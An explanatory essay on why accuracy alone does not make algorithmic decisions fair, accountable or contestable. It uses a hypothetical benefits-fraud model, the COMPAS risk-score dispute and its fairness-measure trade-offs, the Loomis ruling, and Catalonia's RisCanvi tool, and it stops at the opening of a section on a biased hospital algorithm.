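# Accountability and fairness in algorithmic decisions as goals distinct from accuracy

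## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people or to advise the people who make them. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and courts in several American states to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers usually judge such a system by its accuracy, the share of cases in which its prediction matches the recorded outcome. Over the past decade, lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners have argued that accuracy is not enough. A system can predict well and still treat some people worse than others for no good reason. When it makes a mistake, there may be nobody accountable and no way for the person affected to object. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that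 studies how models reach their outputs, took up these concerns early on, with mixed success.

### How old records become a decision

A hypothetical welfare agency wants to find benefit applications that contain serious errors. It starts with several years of old applications, each recorded with the applicant's income, rent and household size, and what an investigator found. Someone at the agency then picks the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. This might be "an investigator found an error worth more than €1,000". A learning algorithm searches the old applications for patterns that go with that outcome and produces the model, a function *f* that takes a new application *x* and returns a score *f(x)*, say between 0 and 1.

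A score affects no one until the agency acts on it. The agency sets a threshold *t* and acts whenever *f(x)* ≥ *t*, in this case by sending the file to an investigator and withholding the payment in the meantime. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, may know only that the payment has not arrived.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), compares two ways of making a decision rule. College admissions officers traditionally debate how much grades, character and special circumstances should count. Under the newer approach, they choose a target, such as an applicant's future grade average, and the weights are calculated from data. The chapter cites research on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households with very high rents and rarely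 left a record of why. Using a model would have forced them to state their goal. The drawback is that anything else they cared about would be left out unless the target included it.

Prediction targets also tend to be things that have already been recorded. Police forces want to predict crime but hold records of arrests, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. A model that predicted arrests with 100% accuracy would reproduce every choice the police had made about whom to arrest.

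### A thousand applications

Suppose the agency receives 1,000 applications and 30 contain serious errors. The base rate, the share of a group that has a given property, is therefore 3%. The table shows three models the agency might use.

| | Flags nobody | Flags 100 people | Flags 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Serious errors missed | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Correct applications flagged | 0 | 80 | 60 |
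| Accuracy | 97% | 91% | 91% |

The model that flags nobody is right about all 970 correct applications and wrong about the other 30, so it is 97% accurate but finds no errors. The model that flags 100 people catches 20 of the 30 errors. It is right about those 20 and about the 890 correct applications it leaves alone, which makes it 91% accurate. The model in the last column flags 60 people, all of whom filled in the form properly. It catches no errors, but it is also 91% accurate because it is right about the other 910 correct applications.

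Accuracy comes out this way because it counts two kinds of mistake as one. A false positive is a flag on a correct application, and a false negative is an error that the model misses. The false positive rate is the share of correct applications that the model flags. For the model that flags 100 applications, it is 80 out of 970, or about 8%. Those 80 applicants wait for their money and have to find old payslips because of a mistake they didn't make. The ten missed errors mostly cost the public money, though some may cost the applicants, who can make errors that reduce their own payments.

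To choose between flagging nobody and flagging 100 people, the agency has to decide how bad each mistake is. Write *h* for the harm of a needless investigation and *m* for the harm of a missed error. Flagging nobody does 30*m* of harm, and flagging 100 people does 10*m* + 80*h*. Flagging 100 people does less harm when 20*m* > 80*h*, that is, when a missed error is more than four times as bad as a needless investigation. Accuracy treats the two mistakes as equally bad (*m* = *h*), so it favours flagging nobody. Data on past applications cannot supply the right ratio of *m* to *h*. Choosing it requires a judgement about people, which is awkward because the two harms fall on different people and it is not obvious that a saving to the taxpayer can make up for a family's late rent.

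The two models may be the same model with different thresholds. If the official raises the threshold *t* of the model that flags 100 people above the highest score it gives, it flags nobody, even though its scores haven't changed. Researchers often report a measure that does not depend on the threshold, called AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen application with an error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put typical models in use at between 0.7 and 0.8. AUC is a better guide to how well a model ranks people, but it doesn't determine where the agency should set the threshold.

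Predictive performance in this wider sense leaves out more than the harm done by mistakes. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists a recurring fault of such systems: good predictions may not lead to good decisions. The agency might predict errors very well and still do more good by redesigning a confusing form. A model also leaves out facts that its designers did not foresee. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment for home care that had a field for foot problems. The assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a model's reliability describes its overall track record, while somebody who disputes a decision is disputing that particular decision. The 91% figure is therefore of limited use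 to any one of the 80.

### Fairness, accountability, interpretability, contestability

Fairness, in its simplest sense, means that a system does not treat some people worse than others without good reason. Researchers have turned this idea into dozens of statistical measures. Most of them compare groups, and some conflict with each other. But comparing groups does not cover everything that people mean by unfair. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes a tool that scores job candidates from video interviews. Journalists found that it gave much higher scores to the same video after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Such a tool could give men and women, or Black and white candidates, the same average scores and still be a poor way to decide who gets a job. Vendors of hiring software advertise that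 their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers a usefully narrow definition from political science. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament or a company and a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only handing out information. Transparency therefore falls short of accountability. An agency can publish its entire source code and face no consequences if nobody with power over the agency reads it.

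Interpretability is harder to define. A common starting point is *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which defines it as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, which differ considerably, both meet this definition. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a second method. Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision made about them and have it reversed if it is wrong.

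A system can have any one of these properties and lack the rest. Suppose the agency replaces its model with a publicly posted scorecard: two points for being born abroad, two for renting a room, and an investigation for anyone who scores four. People can easily work out their own scores, so the card is about as interpretable as a rule can be. But it is unfair to immigrants, the agency hears no appeals, and the consultant who designed it has left without having to justify it to anyone.

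A neural network whose millions of parameters nobody can follow could replace the card and make both kinds of mistake equally often among immigrants and everyone else. It would be fair by that measure, but applicants would still get no reasons and no hearing, and no official would have to defend the network to anyone.

Accountability can exist by itself. For example, the agency's director might appear before a parliamentary committee every quarter, answer questions about the network and risk losing the job over the answers. If the committee only ever asks how much money the agency has recovered, the director keeps a version of the network that flags immigrants far too often, that nobody understands and that no applicant can dispute. This arrangement still meets the definition of accountability, which doesn't require the forum to take the applicant's side.

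The agency could provide contestability alone by keeping the lopsided network, abolishing the committee, and letting any applicant require a caseworker to review the file afresh and lift the flag if the papers are in order. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) defends roughly this arrangement as a fallback that lets people challenge an output when nobody can understand how the system produced it. This would give the 80 real protection, but they would have to use it one at a time, and the network would flag the same sort of people again next month.

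### Why interpretability researchers took an interest

Two papers from 2016 and 2017 gave the idea that explanations could serve these other goals its usual form. In the earlier one, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observes that the standard performance measures need only predictions and true outcomes, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something that those do not contain. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but it is hard to write a formula for ethics or legality. Lipton adds that accuracy and AUC give little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race, which is why demands for fairness often become demands for interpretable models.

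Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that developers want systems to be safe and non-discriminatory as well as good at their task, but often cannot specify completely what that involves. For example, nobody can list every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Developers cannot train a system to meet a criterion they haven't specified, or test whether it does. But if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can judge whether that reasoning is sound by the criteria the developers could not specify.

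Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and calculate with it. A clinical system that aims only to control cholesterol, and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment, has an incomplete objective. By the same reasoning, many systems need no explanation, because either their mistakes have no serious consequences or long experience has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting mail by postal code.

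Lipton illustrates the argument with a case from earlier medical research. A model predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. This matched the records, in which asthmatics died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who could read the rule would probably have questioned it immediately.

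The argument is weakest where it assumes that an explanation lets a reader check the model's reasons. This requires that the explanation be true of the model and that the reader can recognise a bad reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim say only that explanations are one way to make gaps visible, and they concede that research on fairness and privacy had flourished without interpretability because researchers there had formal definitions to work with. This seems right, and it narrows the claim considerably. If the agency defines "fair" as equal false positive rates, it should measure those rates, and explanations will add little. Explanations are useful for finding bad reasons that nobody thought to measure.

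Lipton also warned that "interpretability" has several meanings and that papers switch between them. It may mean that a person could work through the whole model by hand in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians can prove things about how the training will turn out. It may also mean a post-hoc explanation, which can be useful without revealing how the model works. A model can be interpretable in one of these senses but not another. People often call linear models and decision trees interpretable, but a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a small neural network. Even the weights of a linear model can be misleading. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy.

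A developer can also end up, on purpose or by accident, with a post-hoc explanation method that produces plausible but misleading stories. Lipton compares this with college admissions, where officers have credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or gender.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, says in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) that any system a government uses for consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable. Researchers are more self-critical. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument that ordinary evaluations detect failures without explaining where they come from. They propose judging interpretability research by whether anyone acts differently because of it, and admit that much of the field would do badly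 by that standard. Even in 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained about a lack of actionable results.

### Three routes from explanation to the other goals

Who would act differently, and how? There are three answers, and they call for different explanations in the hands of different people.

A developer or auditor can serve fairness by using interpretability to find illegitimate reasons inside a model. This requires what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a global explanation, an account of the patterns the model uses in general. Orgad and colleagues cite work that applies a technique called activation patching to medical language models. The researcher copies internal values from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes, which may reveal that a clinical prediction depends too heavily on the patient's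 demographic details. People who write AI principles have high hopes for this use of interpretability. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that of 28 sets of AI principles that deal with explainability, 26 also deal with fairness. It also reports that some critics find many of the existing tools poor at detecting bias. In the benefits example, if the model receives the applicant's postcode but not their place of birth, the postcode can still act as a proxy for it. A list of the inputs that mattered will not include place of birth, and the agency may wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

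A person affected by a decision needs grounds to challenge it. The relevant explanation is a local one, which gives the reasons for a single decision. Lipton suggested that the explanation has to make claims that could be false, and that there has to be some way to dispute them and change the decision if they are. An applicant can take a claim such as "Your declared rent does not match the land registry" to the landlord, but not "Your risk score was 0.83." In 2016, Lipton found that published work on interpretability hardly addressed how people could contest decisions.

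Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in the account. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, and it may be true. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that it won't matter if she is 34 by the time she has saved the money. With a complicated model both assumptions can be false, and she can't tell from the explanation whether they are. Günther and colleagues want the provider to state, next to each explanation, what the recipient may and may not conclude from it. Their applicant wants to get a loan next time, but someone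 contesting a past decision has the same problem, since a true statement about one changed input may reveal very little about how the model treats anything else.

An overseer, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee, wants to know who is responsible for a decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that software tends to scatter responsibility, because no one seems to have made the decision. The most ambitious answer is to build models whose reasoning passes through steps that a person can inspect. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) proposes this, so that an auditor could trace a bad outcome to the step that produced it instead of blaming the whole system. It remains a proposal, and for many purposes the model's reasoning is the wrong place to look. In the benefits example, 80 people with correct papers face an investigation because of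 where an official set the threshold. An overseer would find this in the minutes of one meeting, not in the network's internals. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues more generally that any kind of record-keeping can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum.

Records do not help when the complaint is about the model itself and the company that owns it will not let anyone inspect it. A regulator would then want proof that the model contains no forbidden mechanism, preferably without seeing all of its details. Orgad and colleagues describe this problem as largely unsolved, even for models whose inner workings are public.

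## Criminal risk scores: when measures of fairness conflict

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a model that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It is the best-known example of a model whose owner keeps its workings secret. Northpointe, an American company that now trades as equivant, designed it to help corrections departments decide how to supervise and treat offenders, and judges later began to use it.

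A COMPAS report draws on a defendant's criminal record and an interview. It gives scores from 1 to 10 on several scales, including the risk of any new crime and the risk of a violent one. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. Most of the 137 questions that critics have described as inputs concern a person's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

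Courts use the scores at different stages. In Broward County, Florida, they mainly inform decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and judges there see the scores in the reports they read before sentencing. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that made COMPAS notorious, describes risk scores as increasingly common at every stage, starting with setting bond.

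### Two readings of the Broward County data

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 random cases suggested that just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted someone as a reoffender if the police arrested them within two years for a new offence, not counting traffic tickets. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

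For the main comparison, they had two full years of records on 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. The percentages below come from their counts. A "flag" means a score of 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Fairness measure that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% | none |
| Share with a flag | 59% | 35% | statistical parity |
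| New arrest, among people with a flag | 63% | 59% | predictive parity |
| Flag, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% | equal false positive rates |
| No flag, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% | equal false negative rates |

COMPAS was right about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown almost nothing about the racial disparity in its errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be flagged as likely to do so, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have received a low risk score. Raising the threshold for a flag to 8 lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

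*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found, using the same data, that differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap in false flags between Black and white defendants. The gap was large even among people with few or no previous offences. After adjustment for age, sex, number of priors and seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

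Northpointe replied that ProPublica was using the wrong test. It argued that what matters to a judge is how often a flag is right, and flags were right about equally often in both groups, a property called predictive parity. In its answer to the company, ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the higher-risk predictions came true in each group. A reanalysis by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp applied a related test called calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in every group, and found no predictive bias by race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

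Calibration matters because, if a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and a 40% risk for Black ones, a judge would have to know the defendant's race to interpret it. COMPAS has this defect with sex. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a judge who interpreted high scores the same way for both would be too hard on women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

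### How both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe had both counted correctly. The reason they could disagree is a matter of arithmetic.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them will reoffend. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those reoffenders whom the model flags. Then the model makes TPR × *pN* correct flags. Let PPV, the precision, be the share of all flags that are correct. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; with a precision of 60%, that is two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

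FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova used this equation to explain the dispute. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision and true positive rate of 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
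| Correct flags (60% of these) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags (60% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A person who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more flags, both correct and wrong. Its wrong flags also fall on a smaller group of people who will never reoffend, 500 compared with 800 in group B.

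Making false positive rates equal requires either missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group or letting precision differ between the groups. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping 60% of its flags correct would leave the model catching only 75 of its 500 reoffenders, compared with 120 of the 200 in group B. In Chouldechova's calculation for Broward County, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate at the same precision would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, whereas COMPAS missed 28%. Chouldechova prefers, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group.

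The equation makes some imbalance unavoidable, but not the particular one COMPAS produced. With ProPublica's counts, the difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones (72% against 52%).

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and people who will not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

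The core of the proof treats scores as probabilities. Let *y* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *x* the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, the share of its members who will reoffend. So (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

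Kleinberg and colleagues also show that allowing small deviations from the three conditions doesn't remove the conflict, because even coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of the two exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on software. A judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same conflict, though there would be no recorded estimates to demonstrate it.

### The case for a single threshold

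If the measures conflict, a court has to choose between them. Some argue that this choice is easy because unequal error rates are not a good sign of unfairness.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues weigh the violent crime that pretrial detention prevents against the burden it places on the defendant and the public. If the burden of detaining one person is equivalent to *c* violent crimes, detention is worthwhile when the probability that this person will commit a violent crime is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the court should detain people whose risk is above 20% and release the rest, whatever their race. Equalizing false positive rates across races would generally require a different threshold for each race. The court might then jail a white defendant with a risk of 15% while releasing a Black defendant with a risk of 18%, and it would be hard to explain to the white defendant why this was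 fair.

On this view, error rates are misleading because they depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the court treats people. A single threshold can produce different false positive rates for two groups with the same average risk if one group has more people at the extremes. Corbett-Davies and Goel developed the argument further in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

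The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) by imagining people who hold coins with known biases. In a simplified version, 100 people in one room have coins with a 60% chance of heads, and 100 people in another have coins with a 40% chance. The best prediction is heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. About 40 coins in the first room will land tails, all of them false positives, while the second room will have no false positives. The false positive rates are therefore 100% and 0%, but it's hard to see how the predictions wronged anybody. Hedden concludes that calibration is the only one of the usual statistical measures that could be a requirement of fairness.

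The coin example is persuasive, but it assumes that everyone knows the true chances. A risk score is an estimate based on the information its designer chose to include, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how that choice can hide discrimination. In their example, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants will reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. The designer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black people. Someone who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot detect the manipulation, so calibration and a single threshold are not enough to show that a secret model does not discriminate.

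It also matters who is harmed by the mistakes. Chouldechova considers a policy in which people with a flag get the maximum penalty and people without one get the minimum. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is then the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. If a flag adds a year in custody, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend spend on average about eleven weeks longer in custody than their white counterparts. Each of them gets the same treatment as a white defendant with the same score, as a defender of the single threshold can point out. But courts jail people on a prediction that is wrong about four times in ten, and in Broward County the wrong flags fell on 805 Black defendants and 349 white ones. The single threshold is a good answer to the charge that the score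 itself treats equal risks unequally. It does much less to justify a severe penalty for a flag. Unequal false positive rates would mean something quite different if a flag brought help, such as a place in a treatment programme.

### What equal error rates would cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated how much making detention more equal across races would reduce public safety. They used 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward County data and trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. Its AUC was 0.75, slightly better than COMPAS's 0.73. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Applying a single risk threshold to everyone prevented the most violent crime, but it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained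 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The next table shows what happened when they required some form of equality. "Low risk" means the person would have gone free under the single threshold. The increase is in violent crime by released defendants, compared with the result under that threshold.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
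| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Statistical parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A 7% increase in violent crime would do serious harm, and some of the victims would probably be Black residents of the same county. However, the estimate depends on keeping the number of detainees fixed. To equalise the rates, the court then has to release some riskier Black defendants and jail less risky white defendants in their place, which is a strange goal. A county could instead release more Black defendants without changing its decisions about white defendants. Crime would still rise, but fewer people would be in jail, and whether that was worth it would depend on *c*. Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave long-term effects out of their calculation and point out that a county might do better to replace detention with supervision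 or social services.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Both sides' figures measure reoffending by arrests. In FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may still have reoffended.

This would matter less if the police missed crimes equally often in every group. Suppose 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, but the police arrest 300 of them in the first group and 200 in the second. The records will show base rates of 30% and 20%. A model trained on those records can be perfectly calibrated to them and still rate the first group as 50% riskier than the second, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Applying a single threshold to these scores would not hold everyone to the same standard.

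ProPublica's comparison is distorted too. Some of its false positives were people who had reoffended without getting caught, and if the police catch white offenders less often, such people were proportionately more common among the white defendants. Nobody knows how large either distortion is. The size probably varies by offence, since arrests for minor drug crimes depend more than arrests for murder on where the police choose to look.

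Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this point to dispute the estimate of a 7% cost. Applying causal methods to ProPublica's data, they conclude that race itself raises the scores and that COMPAS-type models worsen the racial bias already in the data. If so, a fairness constraint may correct a distortion. It makes the model worse at predicting arrests, but not necessarily at predicting crime, which is what the public cares about.

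Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that a loss of accuracy measured against biased records is not automatically a loss of safety, but showing that there is no loss is harder. They note that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist, so any claim that the constrained model predicts crime better depends on an assumption about how arrests and crimes differ. The 2017 estimate also depends on an assumption, that arrests for violence are a good enough stand-in for violence. The loss of safety from equal error rates is therefore uncertain, and neither zero nor 7% is an established figure.

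### Loomis and the warning label

The statistical dispute was about groups, but Eric Loomis complained that he could not check his own score. Wisconsin charged him in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS gave him high scores for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violence. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

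Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. According to the state supreme court's opinion, which appears in full in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, he could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including twelve previous arrests, so he could have corrected a wrong number. Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighted the answers or turned them into a score. The defence's expert testified that the court did not even know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin. Loomis also believed that being male raised his score, but the state said that COMPAS compared men only with other men.

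In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could verify the facts that went into the score and argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. It accepted the use of sex because this made the predictions more accurate, which it thought was good for both defendants and the state. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges may use a score as one factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The difference between these uses is small, because a judge who decides against supervision in the community will usually be sending the person to prison.

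The court also ordered that every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score include a written warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual, that some researchers have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders too high, that nobody has validated them for Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

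*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the warning will not work because it doesn't indicate how strong the criticisms are, judges lack the information to adjust for them, and people tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it, even when the evidence behind it is weak. A judge cannot tell from the statement about minority offenders, for example, whether to discount a Black defendant's score of 7. The calibration results suggest that the judge should not, because Black and white defendants who score 7 are rearrested at the same rate. But if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the judge should discount the score by some unknown amount.

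More fundamentally, warning the judge doesn't help the defendant challenge the score. Loomis's report recorded four new charges or arrests while he was on probation. He could check that number, but he couldn't find out if COMPAS gave those arrests three times the weight they deserved. Later defendants can't find out either, although their judges are now warned of this. Letting a defence expert examine the formula would have resolved the complaint, and a validation study in Wisconsin would have partly resolved it. The *Harvard Law Review* comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or limiting their use until more studies exist.

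Even a successful challenge to the score might not have helped Loomis. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the supreme court concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". A score is almost impossible to contest if the judge can mention it at sentencing and disclaim it on appeal. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they considered, which would at least have given a higher court something to review. Abrahamson also admitted that the supreme court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". At the hearing the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

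Other courts had already disagreed about such tools. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts two Indiana cases. In *Rhodes v. State*, an appeals court worried that a standard scoring model undercut the judge's duty to fit the sentence to the individual, but in *Malenchik v. State*, the Indiana Supreme Court approved scores as a supplement to other evidence.

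### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS remained in use after the controversy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as a tool that judges and parole officers use across the United States, and repeats the doubts about whether the Loomis warnings make judges more sceptical.

Researchers have more recently also studied what happens to defendants when a court adopts a score, which error rates alone cannot show. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention an early experiment in Virginia, where randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted guidelines based on a risk tool. Their defendants were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were on average less risky than those released elsewhere. The effect of COMPAS appears more mixed. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), which has language models debate a young offender's risk in a simulated courtroom, cites a 2024 study by Williams, Papp and Brayne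 in which COMPAS reduced confinement overall but widened racial disparities. It also cites earlier work in which a model with two inputs did as well as COMPAS. If the 2024 result holds up, a county could jail fewer Black defendants than before and still have a wider racial gap in confinement.

The EU's AI Act classes the prediction of reoffending as a high-risk use, which makes it subject to requirements for accuracy and bias control. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Prison staff consult it when advising on parole and sentence conditions. An earlier outside audit found that it missed many reoffenders and that its false positive rates differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

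RisCanvi predicts whether a person will return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release, not whether they will be arrested. A conviction has at least passed through a court, but it usually begins with an arrest, so uneven policing can affect this measure too. The measure is also laborious to compile, because people sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first term, and these cases have to be separated from reoffending. Singh and Castillo worked with specialists in sentence enforcement to turn the legal rules into a program, and used it to label about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, seventeen times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data.

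They then trained simple scoring models with whole-number weights and required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, they searched for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The resulting models were more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller gaps. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. Some gap must remain when base rates differ, but an existing tool's gap may be larger than necessary. In Catalonia 42% of foreigners and 37% of nationals reoffended. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, that difference would make the false positive rate for foreigners only about 1.2 times the rate for nationals.

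The search also produced many models that performed about equally well and sometimes disagreed about the same inmate. Singh and Castillo found less disagreement than the theoretical worst case allows, and they propose resolving it by giving the inmate the lowest risk level that any model assigns, on the view that nobody should stay in prison longer because of an arbitrary choice between equally good models.

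## A hospital programme: accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Nobody can measure how far arrest records misrepresent who commits crimes, because there is no better record to compare them with. In hospitals, researchers can compare what a model predicts with what the hospital cares about, because insurance claims show what a patient's care cost and medical records show how ill the patient is. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, made this comparison for software that American health systems use to identify patients who need extra care. They found that it selected white patients ahead of Black patients who were sicker.

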